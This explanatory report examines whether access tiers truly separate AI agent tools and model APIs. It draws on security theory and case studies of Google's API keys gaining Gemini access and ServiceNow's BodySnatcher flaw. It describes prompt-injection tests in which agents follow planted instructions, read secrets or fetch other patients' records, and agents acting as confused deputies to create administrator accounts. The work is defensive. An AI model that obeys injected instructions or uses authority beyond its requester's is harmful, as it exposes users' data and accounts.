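# Whether restricted access tiers give real separation for AI agent tools and model APIs

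## What an access tier is and what would make it a real boundary

An access tier is a level of permission that sets what a group of users or programs may get from a shared system. Tiers are common in software. For example, most of a company's staff may be able to read a record that only a few administrators can change. In AI, tiers take two main forms. Software firms sell AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling a series of programs, known as tools. These firms give different users access to different tools. The companies that build the models may also offer the same model to the public with safeguards and to vetted customers with fewer, usually through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. In both cases, requests can reach the same capability by several routes, or paths.

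A company's internal system might offer three ways to create an administrator account. An employee can use the web console after logging in with a password and a second factor, such as a code on a phone. A program can use an API that accepts requests only from existing accounts. The third way is a chat channel, added so that staff can ask for help from their messaging program, that passes requests to an agent that can create accounts. To use the channel, a caller needs a secret, which is the same for everyone who connects that way, and an email address, which determines whom the agent acts for. AppOmni, a security company, reported a flaw of this kind in ServiceNow's business software in October 2025.

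An outsider who has the secret and knows an administrator's email address does not have to go through the login page, so even an excellent second factor there won't stop them. A capability is only as well protected as the path that is easiest to get through without permission, and money spent on the console improves that protection only if the console is the weakest path. Nominal gating is a restriction that holds on the advertised path while another path reaches the same capability without it. Separation means that nothing a lower-tier caller can do yields what the provider reserves for the higher tier. The two look the same from the console, which is a large part of why they are hard to judge.

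### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

An access check has two parts, authentication and authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting that party access. Suppose an employee called Maria messages a helpdesk agent. Authentication establishes that the message comes from Maria's own session and not from somebody who typed in her address. Authorization determines that she may reset her own password through the agent but may not make herself an administrator. The chat channel above fails at authentication, so the system would apply even perfect authorization rules to the wrong person.

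For agents, authorization has two parts. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes tool gating, which the paper calls capability gating, from per-call authorization. Tool gating determines which tools an agent can see and call, while per-call authorization checks each concrete call, including its argument values, before it runs. For example, tool gating can give a support agent a refund tool but no tool for deleting customers. Per-call authorization would also check whether this refund, of this amount, may go to this account. The paper's central example is an agent with a legitimate tool for updating a merchant's payout account. Software can easily confirm that the new account number has the right format, but this doesn't show whether the account belongs to the merchant or a thief, because the format is the same for both.

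Ambient authority is permission a program has because of where it runs or which credentials it can reach, rather than because anyone decided to grant it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs in a container (a sealed-off software environment) and also holds the keys to a company's cloud storage. The agent can use those keys while it works through a stranger's code, although reading code does not require them. Prompt injection makes this access more dangerous. It is text in material an agent reads that steers the agent towards actions its user did not ask for. An example is a comment in a code repository that tells the agent to delete all files.

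Goel tried both on a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with ten runs for each scenario. Without defences, the agent accessed secrets in its environment in every run and followed the planted instructions in nine runs out of ten. We can't infer much from ten runs of one model, since superseded, about how often a current agent would do the same. But the keys would be exposed whichever model the company installed, because the exposure comes from the environment.

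A designer also cannot simply forbid agents to take instructions from what they read. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a tool's documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not use the tool. They describe an agent that is asked to summarize one item in a project's issue list, finds that the item depends on a second one, and sensibly summarizes both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably establish where an instruction came from.

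### The confused deputy

The combination of borrowed authority and outside influence is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also set the compiler to collect statistics on its own use in a file in the system directory, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

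The mistake is hard to identify. The code for writing debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence. Refusing writes to the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file in the directory exposed, and refusing writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and had no way to mark which of them a given write relied on. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its caller and is led to use that authority for the caller.

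Tymshare first tried to patch the problem with a system call that let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. Some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a system based on capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both name an object and prove the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one, so the compiler wouldn't need to check which file names to refuse.

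Quarkslab, a security firm, reproduced the problem with a model in place of the compiler. It built a medical assistant with a tool that fetches a patient's history by number. When a logged-in patient requested the history under someone else's number, the assistant returned it. Quarkslab then added a line to the assistant's standing instructions limiting it to the logged-in patient. This blocked the plain request, but an instruction hidden in a document the assistant read still got it to retrieve the other patient's record. Changing the tool solved the problem. The tool can either check the requested number against the identity in the login session or take the number directly from the session, so that the model can't choose it. Quarkslab designed the demonstration to fail and used a small model from 2024. A newer model might well resist the hidden instruction more often, but the repaired tool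 doesn't rely on that resistance.

A tier can also fail without any text from an attacker. Goel describes an enterprise agent that works under company-wide credentials. An employee with no access to a certain code repository asks the agent to retrieve something from it. The agent does so, which gives the employee a higher tier of access even though every component worked as designed.

Several recent designs return to something like Hardy's tickets. In *AgentCap* (2026), a policy engine checks each tool call the model proposes and, if the call passes, issues a signed, short-lived token for that action, resource and session. A gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which covers coding agents, keeps all permissions in the harness, the ordinary program that runs the model. Each permission combines a type of effect, such as writing a file, with a condition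 on the arguments, such as the file being inside the project directory. The harness allows a call only if its effect and arguments match a permission. Injected text can therefore change what the model proposes without adding to what the harness permits. It could still steer the agent into doing harm within those permissions, such as ruining the project directory.

### Where the check has to stand

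The three-path example violates complete mediation, another principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every protected object for authority, whichever path the access takes, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system must also have a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, and that its designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since permissions may have changed in the meantime.

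In the account-creation example, complete mediation puts the check in the function that creates accounts. The console, the API and the chat channel can also have their own checks. If another team later adds a fourth path without having read the security policy, the check in the function will cover that path too, unlike a check in the console. The check still depends on correctly identifying who made the request, which is why the requirement to identify the source matters.

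For agents, it is less obvious where "the function" is. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes and has to comment on one issue in a project. The right permission would let it write in that comment box and do nothing else on the site. Nobody can sensibly write that rule in terms of clicks. One system they discuss, ceLLMate, applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, because every click that affects the site produces one of those messages.

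A model used to check requests can read them in context, which a fixed rule cannot, but Christodorescu and colleagues object that such a guard works only with some probability. One that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests leaves 1% that an attacker can exploit. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of at least one success in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts are not independent, and a determined attacker learns from each refusal, so these figures probably understate the attacker's chances. Such a guard can still be useful, but it lacks the certainty of a comparison between two account numbers, so a provider that relies on one also has to limit and watch repeated attempts.

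### Separation, stated exactly

"Nothing a lower-tier caller can do" is a strong phrase, and computer science has a precise version of something close to it. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, treat a system as a state machine. Users issue commands, commands change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. A history w is a sequence of pairs (u, c), meaning that user u issued command c. Now take a group of users G and a set of commands A, and delete from w every pair in which a member of G used a command in A. Call the remainder P(w). The group G, using A, does not interfere with a second group G′ if, for every history w and every user v in G′,

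view(v, w) = view(v, P(w)),

where view(v, w) is what v sees after w. In other words, the second group sees just what it would have seen had the first group never issued those commands.

One of their examples is already an access tier. Only a single "Security Officer" is entitled to use the commands that change who may do what. Other people can still type those commands, and the policy holds if deleting their attempts from any history changes no user's output.

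For access tiers in general the definition needs a small adaptation, because the reserved thing may be an effect on the world or an answer from a model, as well as a change in what another user sees. Let L be the lower-tier callers. Let E(w) be the reserved effects that history w brings about, such as new administrator accounts, and let P_L(w) be w with every request from L deleted. The tiers are separate if, for every possible history w:

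- E(w) = E(P_L(w)), so that lower-tier requests make no difference to the reserved effects; and
- no caller in L receives an output that the provider reserves for the higher tier.

This means that no sequence of lower-tier requests can produce an effect or output reserved for the higher tier. The requirement is strict mainly because it covers "every possible history". That includes sequences of requests that are harmless one at a time, requests that enter by a path the provider has forgotten, and mixed histories in which a lower-tier caller leaves a piece of text that a privileged agent reads a week later. Hardy's compiler fails the test because the billing file would have survived if the user's request were deleted from the history.

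Hardly any deployed system meets this definition, partly for good reasons. Taken strictly, it forbids things everybody wants. For example, an employee could not request an administrator account and receive it after an authorized manager approves, because the account would not exist without the employee's request. Even a login page breaks strict noninterference, since rejecting a password tells the caller that the guess was wrong. Goguen and Meseguer also give a conditional form of their definition, which lets one user's commands affect others once somebody entitled to do so has passed on the permission. A real policy is therefore a rule with a list of intended releases, and it is hard to write that list correctly.

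Other gaps come from what the theory leaves out. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside authentication, so they assume the u in each pair is the true user. In the chat-channel example, the system would record "administrator, create account", and checking the policy against that record would find no violation. They also set aside what a user can infer from permitted outputs and what users learn outside the system.

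Goguen and Meseguer propose to verify a policy for a state machine with a known set of commands by induction, checking each command in turn. Nobody has a comparable method for a large language model, so where a model makes the access decision, the provider can offer only test results. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that even for conventional systems the requirement is negative, so a designer can establish it only by showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. A careful provider can usually make only the weaker claim that, on the paths it knows about, correctly identified callers obtain the reserved capability only through releases it intended, apart from some rate of failure under test.

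### Five questions to put to a tier

How far a system falls short of full separation depends on its architecture, and five questions cover most of the relevant facts. The answers don't add up to a score, because a system can do well on four questions and still fail as a boundary because of the fifth.

1. Does each tier have its own credential? A credential is whatever a caller presents as proof, such as a password, a key or a token. If two tiers accept the same one, the system cannot tell their callers apart, and no later rule can repair that. The same holds one step further in, where an agent uses one powerful credential for all its users. Goel's suggested remedy is a token limited to the permissions of the user who is asking, at the price of more machinery for managing tokens and some loss of convenience.

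2. Does the check stand at the resource, on every path? This is complete mediation turned into a question. An answer requires a list of the paths, including the ones meant for partners, for recovery and for other agents, and a provider may not have such a list.

3. Do code and data that the model cannot alter make the decision? Mellafe Zuvic takes a strict line here: no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even when somebody prepares it in advance. If a model helps to compile the list of approved payout accounts, the same injected text that corrupts a call could corrupt the list that the call has to match.

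4. What do the tiers share underneath? Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, because each one is a possible route for information between users. Tiers may have servers, stored data or secrets in common. Two tiers of a model API may run on the very same model, with only a safety classifier between the public and the reserved answers (a second model that judges requests or outputs and blocks or redirects those in restricted areas). In that case the boundary is as good as the classifier.

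5. Can a caller get the reserved capability elsewhere? A partner's account might provide it, or a rival's model, or an older interface that nobody has switched off. The old interface is a path like any other, and leaving it open is a flaw in the design. A rival's model is outside the provider's control, and a tier can be perfectly sound and still keep very little from anybody if the same thing is on sale next door.

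## Google API keys: public map keys that became Gemini credentials

Google used one kind of credential for two very different levels of access. To show a Google map, a web page needs an API key, a string of characters that it sends to Google with each request. The visitor's browser must have the key to load the map, so anyone can find it in the page's source. Google also accepted keys of this kind for the Gemini API, which lets programs use Google's language models and the files customers upload for them. As a result, some keys that had been in public web pages for years started to work for the Gemini API.

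### What the key was for

Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains that a standard key links a request to a project, the unit in which a customer groups the Google services it uses. This lets Google bill the right customer and count the request against that customer's quota. The key doesn't identify the person or program making the request, so Google's permission system can't check the caller's rights. An older Google help page notes that customers often use such keys for public data for this reason.

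This is good enough for a map. A stranger who copies the key from a shop's website can load maps at the shop's expense, but won't see anything private. Google told developers that publishing the key was fine. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, reported that the security checklist for Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, stated that Firebase keys "are not secret" and that developers could put them in code that runs on users' devices. This was sound advice for Firebase, which protects its customers' data with separate access rules. Google's Maps documentation instructed developers to paste the key into the web page.

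### How an old key gained new permissions

*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, 2026) describes how such a key became dangerous. Leon works at Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials. In his example, a developer creates a key for a map and publishes it as Google instructs. Three years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API on the same project for an internal prototype, and the published key now works for Gemini too. Google didn't ask for confirmation or email anyone, so the developer who published the key had no reason to remove it.

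The rule that produced this result is short. Let E be the set of services enabled on a project that accept API keys. An owner can also restrict a key to a list of services, R. The key then works for:

- every service in E, if the owner has not restricted the key to particular services; or
- only the services in both E and R, if the owner has.

An unrestricted key therefore has no fixed permissions. It could call only Maps while E contained only Maps, but once somebody added Gemini to E, every unrestricted key in the project could call Gemini too, including the ones already on public web pages. A key with Maps as the only entry in R would still have been limited to Maps.

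Someone who copied an affected key could read files that the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini, along with cached content, which is material stored with Google to avoid resending it with every request. They could also run the models at the owner's expense. Leon estimates that heavy use could cost thousands of dollars a day. It could also use up the owner's quota and stop the owner's service from working.

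The Gemini API checked the key on every request, as complete mediation requires. But the project's owner and a visitor to its website could send the same key, so the check couldn't show which of them had made the request.

### What Truffle Security found

Leon reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 Google keys that worked with Gemini in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 terabytes of web pages. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google itself.

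One of the Google keys was in the source of a public website for a Google product. Copies in the Internet Archive showed that it had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and nothing on the page used generative AI. When Leon's team used the key to request a list of available Gemini models, the API returned the list.

The study counted keys that worked, but not how many were abused or how many of the projects had private files stored in Gemini. If a project had no such files, an attacker could still run up a bill but would have found nothing to read. The count is probably too low, because a crawl of web pages misses keys inside mobile apps. Quokka, a mobile security company, found more than 35,000 different Google keys in a scan of 250,000 Android apps, but that figure includes all Google keys, whether or not they worked with Gemini.

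The evidence of actual losses is anecdotal. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) cites a Reddit user who reported $82,314 in charges over two days in February 2026, compared with a usual $180 a month. The article also says it was not known whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds a developer's report of a $1 million bill and a small Canadian business's report of a $10,000 one, and presents these as consequences of the flaw. But a key can also leak in other ways, such as through a public code repository, so we can't tell from these reports how many of the losses began with an old map key.

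Truffle Security sells tools for this kind of problem, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. Its count of working keys is more trustworthy than the billing stories it collected, because it gave Google the full list and Google began blocking the keys.

### From "intended behaviour" to privilege escalation

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Truffle Security objected, and by 1 December it had sent examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December, Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the list of exposed keys.

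On 12 December Google shared a repair plan. It had already begun to block exposed keys from Gemini and promised to fix the underlying cause before Truffle Security published. On 13 January 2026 it classified the flaw as a "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ", meaning that the flaw gave callers permissions they were not supposed to have. Google was still working on the underlying cause on 2 February. The 90 days Truffle Security had allowed before publication ended on 19 February, and Leon published the findings on 25 February. According to PPC Land, the Firebase and Maps pages still had their old advice then, with no warning about Gemini.

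### Customer mistake or design fault

Google's first answer had some merit. Owners could restrict a key to Maps, and a key restricted that way in 2020 would not have worked for Gemini when it launched years later. Google Cloud's documentation describes unrestricted keys as insecure and recommends restrictions for anything in production. Google Cloud's *API Keys Overview* also warns customers against exposing credentials publicly, and the Maps documentation included a reminder to restrict the key. The customer also had to enable Gemini, and a team that built its prototype in a separate project would have avoided the problem.

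There are still three reasons to put most of the blame on the design. New keys were unrestricted by default. Google also gave inconsistent advice, telling developers in the Firebase checklist that keys weren't secret and in the Google Cloud overview to keep them secure. A developer deciding in 2020 whether to leave a map key unrestricted could only consider the services that existed then.

Google lets developers restrict which services a key can call and which websites can use it. Developers who set only a website restriction could still have exposed Gemini. That restriction is the obvious choice for a map, but it relies on the referrer, a line in each request that names the page it came from. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide from a company that scans apps for security problems, points out that a script can fake this line.

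Leon argues that the order of events makes this a privilege escalation. The developer published a harmless key, which then became a secret without anyone telling the developer. This seems right, because Google decided what its services would accept and could have notified owners or excluded their old keys when they enabled Gemini. If a key is safe only when its owner predicts every service a colleague might later enable, many owners will get it wrong, as Google's own teams did. Still, customers could always restrict their keys, and those who did so properly were protected. The main fault was that Google made the unsafe setting the default and then expanded what it allowed.

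### Why some repairs separate the tiers and others don't

Google's first fix was to look for leaked keys and block them from Gemini. This leaves attackers fewer usable keys, but it doesn't stop an attacker who finds a key before Google does. Keys can also keep working after they are withdrawn. According to TechRadar's *Experts find Google API keys are still usable*, researchers at the security company Aikido deleted Google keys in ten trials, and the keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes. Google closed Aikido's report without a fix because it considers the delay a known property of the system. Aikido tested deletion by the owner, so Google's own blocking of leaked keys may work faster.

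Asking owners to restrict their keys protects only the keys that somebody remembers to check. A company may have dozens of projects, and the person who created a key may have left.

Google went further on 19 June 2026, when the Gemini API began rejecting every unrestricted standard key, according to a copy of Google's documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), a website that tracks changes to developer products. A standard key now works with Gemini only if its restriction list includes Gemini, so enabling Gemini on a project no longer changes what an old, unrestricted map key can do. Because the API itself enforces this rule, it also covers keys that their owners have forgotten. Truffle Security reports that Google also began requiring at least one service restriction on new keys created in its cloud console.

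The larger change is a new type of credential called an authorization key, or auth key. According to Google's Gemini documentation, each auth key belongs to a service account, an identity that Google's permission system assigns to a program. Google treats a request made with the key as coming from that account, so it can check what the account is allowed to do. By default, an auth key works only with the Gemini API. Since 28 May 2026, every new key from AI Studio, Google's website for Gemini developers, has been an auth key.

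If Gemini accepted only auth keys, a standard key published for a map could never give access to it, regardless of which services the owner enabled or forgot to restrict. This would separate the map service from Gemini because they would no longer share a credential. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, has rules on token audiences that serve a similar purpose.

Anyone who copies an auth key can act as its service account, so a developer who puts one in a web page exposes Gemini again. Google tells developers to treat Gemini keys like passwords and keep them on a server. It also notes that requests made with auth keys don't appear in the usage metrics for service accounts. An owner who suspects theft has to check billing and API usage instead.

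### Whether the September deadline took effect

Google announced that the Gemini API would reject all standard keys, including restricted ones, in September 2026. Its documentation still had this notice on 7 September. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to that documentation, records that an update on 16 September kept the deadline, but that Google removed the notice on 26 September.

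Google has most likely postponed or dropped the full September cut-off, as there is no sign that it happened. Google's release notes (2026) run into October and don't mention it, but this is weak evidence because they don't mention the June change either. Abbi Labs' guide, which was written after the deadline and draws on Google's documentation, lists only unrestricted standard keys as rejected. The September deadline still stood when Truffle Security wrote that the changes fixed the core issue.

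Moving customers to the new keys may have been harder than Google expected. In *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the Gemini API rejected the new keys when called through Google's own Python library. The report shows how a full cut-off could break a working application, though one complaint can't explain a change of policy.

Without the cut-off, a standard key still works with Gemini if Gemini is on the key's list of allowed services. Abbi Labs describes how this can happen in apps built with coding agents. The agent finds the Firebase key already in the app's code, reuses it for a new Gemini feature and adds Gemini to the list. The app then sends every visitor a key that works with Gemini, as the old map pages did. Since the June change, a person or agent has to add Gemini to the list, whereas before it was enough to enable Gemini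 on the project.

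## ServiceNow: a chat interface that reached the same agents without a login

ServiceNow makes software that large organizations use to run internal services such as IT support. Other programs could reach the software's AI agents through two interfaces, one that required a ServiceNow account and another, which ServiceNow had built for an older chatbot, that didn't. The second interface had the kind of flaw described in the earlier chat-channel example. AppOmni discovered the flaw and named it BodySnatcher. It is listed as CVE-2025-12420 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

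### Two interfaces into one queue

The older interface belongs to Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot. Virtual Agent matches each user request to a "topic" and runs it. A topic is a workflow that a developer has written for one task, such as filing a ticket or resetting a password, and Virtual Agent can do only what its topics contain. The Virtual Agent API lets employees use these topics from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. Every chat integration sends its messages to the same web address, and each message names a "provider", a record that determines how ServiceNow authenticates the integration and reads its messages.

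The newer interface came with Now Assist AI Agents, the application that adds AI agents to the platform. The interface follows the agent-to-agent protocol, a standard that lets one company's agents give tasks to another's. A caller needed an existing ServiceNow account, and AppOmni reports that nobody could bypass this requirement.

However, the newer API, which required a login, only converted each request to Virtual Agent's format and put it in Virtual Agent's queue, where a topic started the agent. ServiceNow had also added providers for AI agents to the older API, so a message sent there could enter the same queue and start the same agents. The login therefore protected only one route to the agents, which violated complete mediation.

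### A shared secret and an email address

The chat API had to identify the program sending a message and the person it was for. Chen explains on ServiceNow's website that ServiceNow authenticates the provider, then uses an email address in the request to link the person to a ServiceNow account. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* likewise describes a script that typically matches users by email.

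This can be reasonable. Suppose Maria messages the chatbot from Teams, which has already logged her in. If only her company's Teams integration has the secret for its provider, ServiceNow can trust the email address that the integration sends. The address identifies Maria, and the secret shows that the message comes from a program that has checked who she is.

But ServiceNow shipped the new agent providers with the same unchanging secret for every customer. Anyone who learned it could use it against any company where those providers were active. The secret alone gave an attacker little, because Virtual Agent still treated the caller as an unknown outsider. The email address was also harmless alone, since ServiceNow wouldn't link it to an account for a caller without the secret.

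Together they let an outsider impersonate any user in a conversation. The new providers used basic account linking, which didn't require a second factor, so the system accepted an email address, which is often public, as proof of identity. Meta's account-recovery assistant also didn't verify that a caller owned an account.

AppOmni considered even this combination a small risk. An attacker could send human support staff a message that appeared to come from an administrator, and perhaps persuade them to act on it, but replies went to a preset address, so the attacker couldn't read them. The risk may have been greater for some companies. If a company had written a topic that changed payroll details, for example, impersonation alone might have done serious damage.

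### From a false identity to an administrator account

AppOmni found an internal ServiceNow topic that could start any active agent, deployed or not, as long as the user had the necessary permissions. Administrators generally understood that, outside testing, an agent could run only in a channel where they had deployed it and enabled Now Assist. They had little chance of noticing the exception because customers couldn't open the topic in ServiceNow's design tool.

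The topic still depended on the user's permissions, so it didn't let an unknown outsider do anything, but those permissions didn't stop someone impersonating an administrator.

The attacker also needed a useful agent to run. ServiceNow's Now Assist AI Agents came with example agents, including one for managing records that could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records, so this agent could create an administrator. A real administrator could already do that, which may be why the agent didn't look dangerous. The agent also had the same identifier at every customer, so an attacker who had studied one installation could find it in all the others.

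In AppOmni's demonstration, a caller with no account impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new user with the administrator role. The caller then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

Neither single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many systems, nor the second factor prevented this, because both apply only at the login page. By the time the attacker reached that page, they had a real account with an administrator role. AppOmni argues that requiring single sign-on for that login wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker could have told the agent to allow direct logins.

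Human approval protects a reserved action only if the caller can't supply the approval. The example agent's one safeguard was a supervised mode, in which it asked for confirmation before creating each record. But the agent accepted the answer from the same conversation, so the attacker could approve their own request without seeing the question.

### Dates, severity and exploitation

Aaron Costello, AppOmni's chief of security research, reported the flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow released a fix on 30 October and emailed its customers. According to The Stack, a technology news site, ServiceNow kept its short advisory on a portal that only customers could read.

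ServiceNow published an advisory on 12 January 2026, two days before AppOmni planned to publish its findings. ServiceNow told Costello it had waited to give customers who run the software on their own servers time to update. The catalogue entry from MITRE (2026), the organization that runs CVE, shows that ServiceNow reserved the CVE number on 28 October, so only its publication was delayed, although The Stack describes the number itself as a late addition.

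The flaw affected two applications:

- Now Assist AI Agents, before versions 5.1.18 and 5.2.19; and
- Virtual Agent API, before versions 3.15.2 and 4.0.4.

ServiceNow's advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, mentions an update to "the majority of hosted instances". The CVE record adds that hosted customers with unique configurations received updates separately. Those customers had good reason to check which version they were running, so AppOmni was slightly too reassuring when it told customers whose software ServiceNow hosts that they didn't need to do anything.

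ServiceNow rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists this score but no independent assessment on the same scale. The high score makes sense because an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim.

ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in January 2026. In June, Fadilpašić (2026), in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, reported a separate incident in which someone had apparently abused a bug in a ServiceNow API to access customer data.

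The lack of evidence is somewhat reassuring, but an attack would have been easy to miss. Costello told TechInformed, a business technology publication, that conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user. An attack would look like an administrator making a request and an agent carrying it out. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as a network address that the administrator doesn't normally use, or a new account with an outside email address. How much we can rely on ServiceNow's statement therefore depends on whether it checked for such signs.

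### How far to trust AppOmni's account

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it also sells products that monitor and protect ServiceNow's agents, and it promotes them at the end of its article about the flaw. The claim is hard to test because "AI-driven" has no agreed definition. By severity score alone, the same platform has since had worse flaws. The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026) covers three with the maximum score of 10, which could let attackers run code or database commands without logging in.

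Costello also told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because they all received the example agent by default. The conditions he describes in his own article are narrower. ServiceNow supplied the agent when a customer installed the AI agents application, and the secret worked only where the new providers were active. AppOmni reports that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected applications. This suggests many large companies may have been exposed, but AppOmni's customers aren't a random sample, and some may not have had an affected version.

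AppOmni's statement that an attacker needed only an email address leaves out the shared secret. The omission makes little practical difference, because an attacker who obtained the secret once could use it against every exposed customer.

The CVE record makes only the narrower claim that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. It doesn't mention the shared secret, the internal topic or what the example agent could do. TechInformed recommends this wording to companies assessing their exposure.

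The two accounts are compatible. Administrators are entitled to create other administrators, so AppOmni's full takeover is one example of what the CVE record describes. The demonstration is also credible, because AppOmni explained each step in detail and ServiceNow credited Costello with the discovery, replaced the secret and removed the agent he had used. AppOmni has a commercial interest, but that gives more reason to doubt its superlatives than its description of how the flaw worked.

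### Whether the AI agent was essential

BodySnatcher was an authentication flaw that an AI agent made much worse. If ServiceNow had given each customer its own secret and required a second factor for account linking, an outsider couldn't have impersonated the administrator. The example agent would still have been too powerful, but the outsider couldn't have used it.

Without the agent, the outsider could still have impersonated people. But by AppOmni's account, this would have led to a one-way message to support staff rather than the control of the whole system that it demonstrated. TechTarget's *News brief* similarly describes weak chatbot authentication that became more serious once ServiceNow added AI agents.

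The agent did what an administrator appeared to be asking for, and the attack contained no hidden instructions. A model that was better at resisting prompt injection wouldn't have solved the problem, because creating an account is a normal request from an administrator. A conventional program that could write to any table would have been just as dangerous if an outsider could reach it in the same way.

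Still, the agent could do more for the attacker than a typical chatbot topic, which follows steps that a developer has chosen. It could turn a request in ordinary language into changes to any table. It could also use the result of one step in the next. Giving the new account a role required the account's identifier, which the attacker couldn't see because the replies went elsewhere, but the agent had it from creating the account.

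ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", although the record describes impersonation. The category fits the example agent, which had far more power than an example needs, but fits the shared secret less well. A company that read only the category might limit what its agents can do and leave weak account linking in place, which would reduce the damage from an impersonation without preventing one.

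### What the patch closed and what customers still have to configure

ServiceNow replaced the providers' secret and removed the example agent. Either change would have stopped the attack as AppOmni demonstrated it. The new versions of the two applications may include other fixes, but the CVE record doesn't describe any. AppOmni's article doesn't explain whether each customer now has a different secret. If customers still share one, anyone who learns it could impersonate users wherever account linking still requires only an email address.

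Customers can reduce this risk by requiring a second factor when ServiceNow links a person to an account. ServiceNow already offered such an option, and it documents one for its text-message integration that combines a verification question with a second factor. AppOmni warns that selecting a stricter type of linking isn't enough, because the script that links the accounts also has to carry out the extra check.

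Authentication for the chat interface also depends partly on configuration. ServiceNow's *Review the inbound REST endpoint and configure inbound authentication* tells administrators to select "Requires authentication". According to documentation for an older release, an integration can use a fixed token with or without a separate login. A customer that required both the token and a login would probably have stopped an outsider who had only the shared secret. The documentation also shows that ServiceNow designed these tokens for ordinary chat integrations, and the agent providers inherited the design.

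The newer interface has similar settings. According to ServiceNow's setup instructions, an administrator can turn authentication on or off for each agent-to-agent endpoint, so a customer could remove the login that AppOmni found no way to bypass. ServiceNow also documents a switch that allows outside agents to use a customer's agents. Such a switch separates the tiers only if it also controls requests through the chat interface.

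The other remaining risk is the agents that customers build. A custom agent that can change any record would pose the same danger as the example agent, and ServiceNow's patch can't remove it. AppOmni recommends that companies review agents before they go live and disable those they no longer use. ServiceNow's administration tools can require approval for new agents and list those unused for 90 days. These steps matter because the internal topic could run any active agent, including one the customer had never deployed to a channel. AppOmni doesn't mention any change to that topic among the repairs.

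Costello told The Stack that customers have limited control over ServiceNow's agents and mostly have to wait for the company to fix such flaws. This is fair for the shared secret and the internal topic, which ServiceNow created and customers had little reason to examine. It's less true of account linking and custom agents, where customers make more of the decisions.

AppOmni had also found a way for employees with few permissions to misuse more powerful agents. ServiceNow didn't treat this as a vulnerability. An employee can turn these agents into confused deputies by putting instructions in a ticket and waiting for an agent working for a more privileged colleague to read it. The agent may follow the instructions. It may also use other agents, because the default settings group agents into teams and let them find each other. CyberScoop reports that these attacks worked even with ServiceNow's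 protection against prompt injection turned on.

ServiceNow replied that this behaviour was intentional and updated its documentation. The feature was still on by default when AdExchanger covered the dispute in *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. ServiceNow has a reason to keep it, because specialized agents are more useful when they can work together. Costello thinks customers should have to turn the feature on themselves. Customers who keep it can put agents with different functions in separate teams and require human approval for powerful actions. Approval is more likely to work here than in BodySnatcher because the confirmation request would go to the privileged colleague, who could refuse it but would first have to notice that something was wrong.

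## Meta's account-recovery assistant: a password reset without proof of ownership

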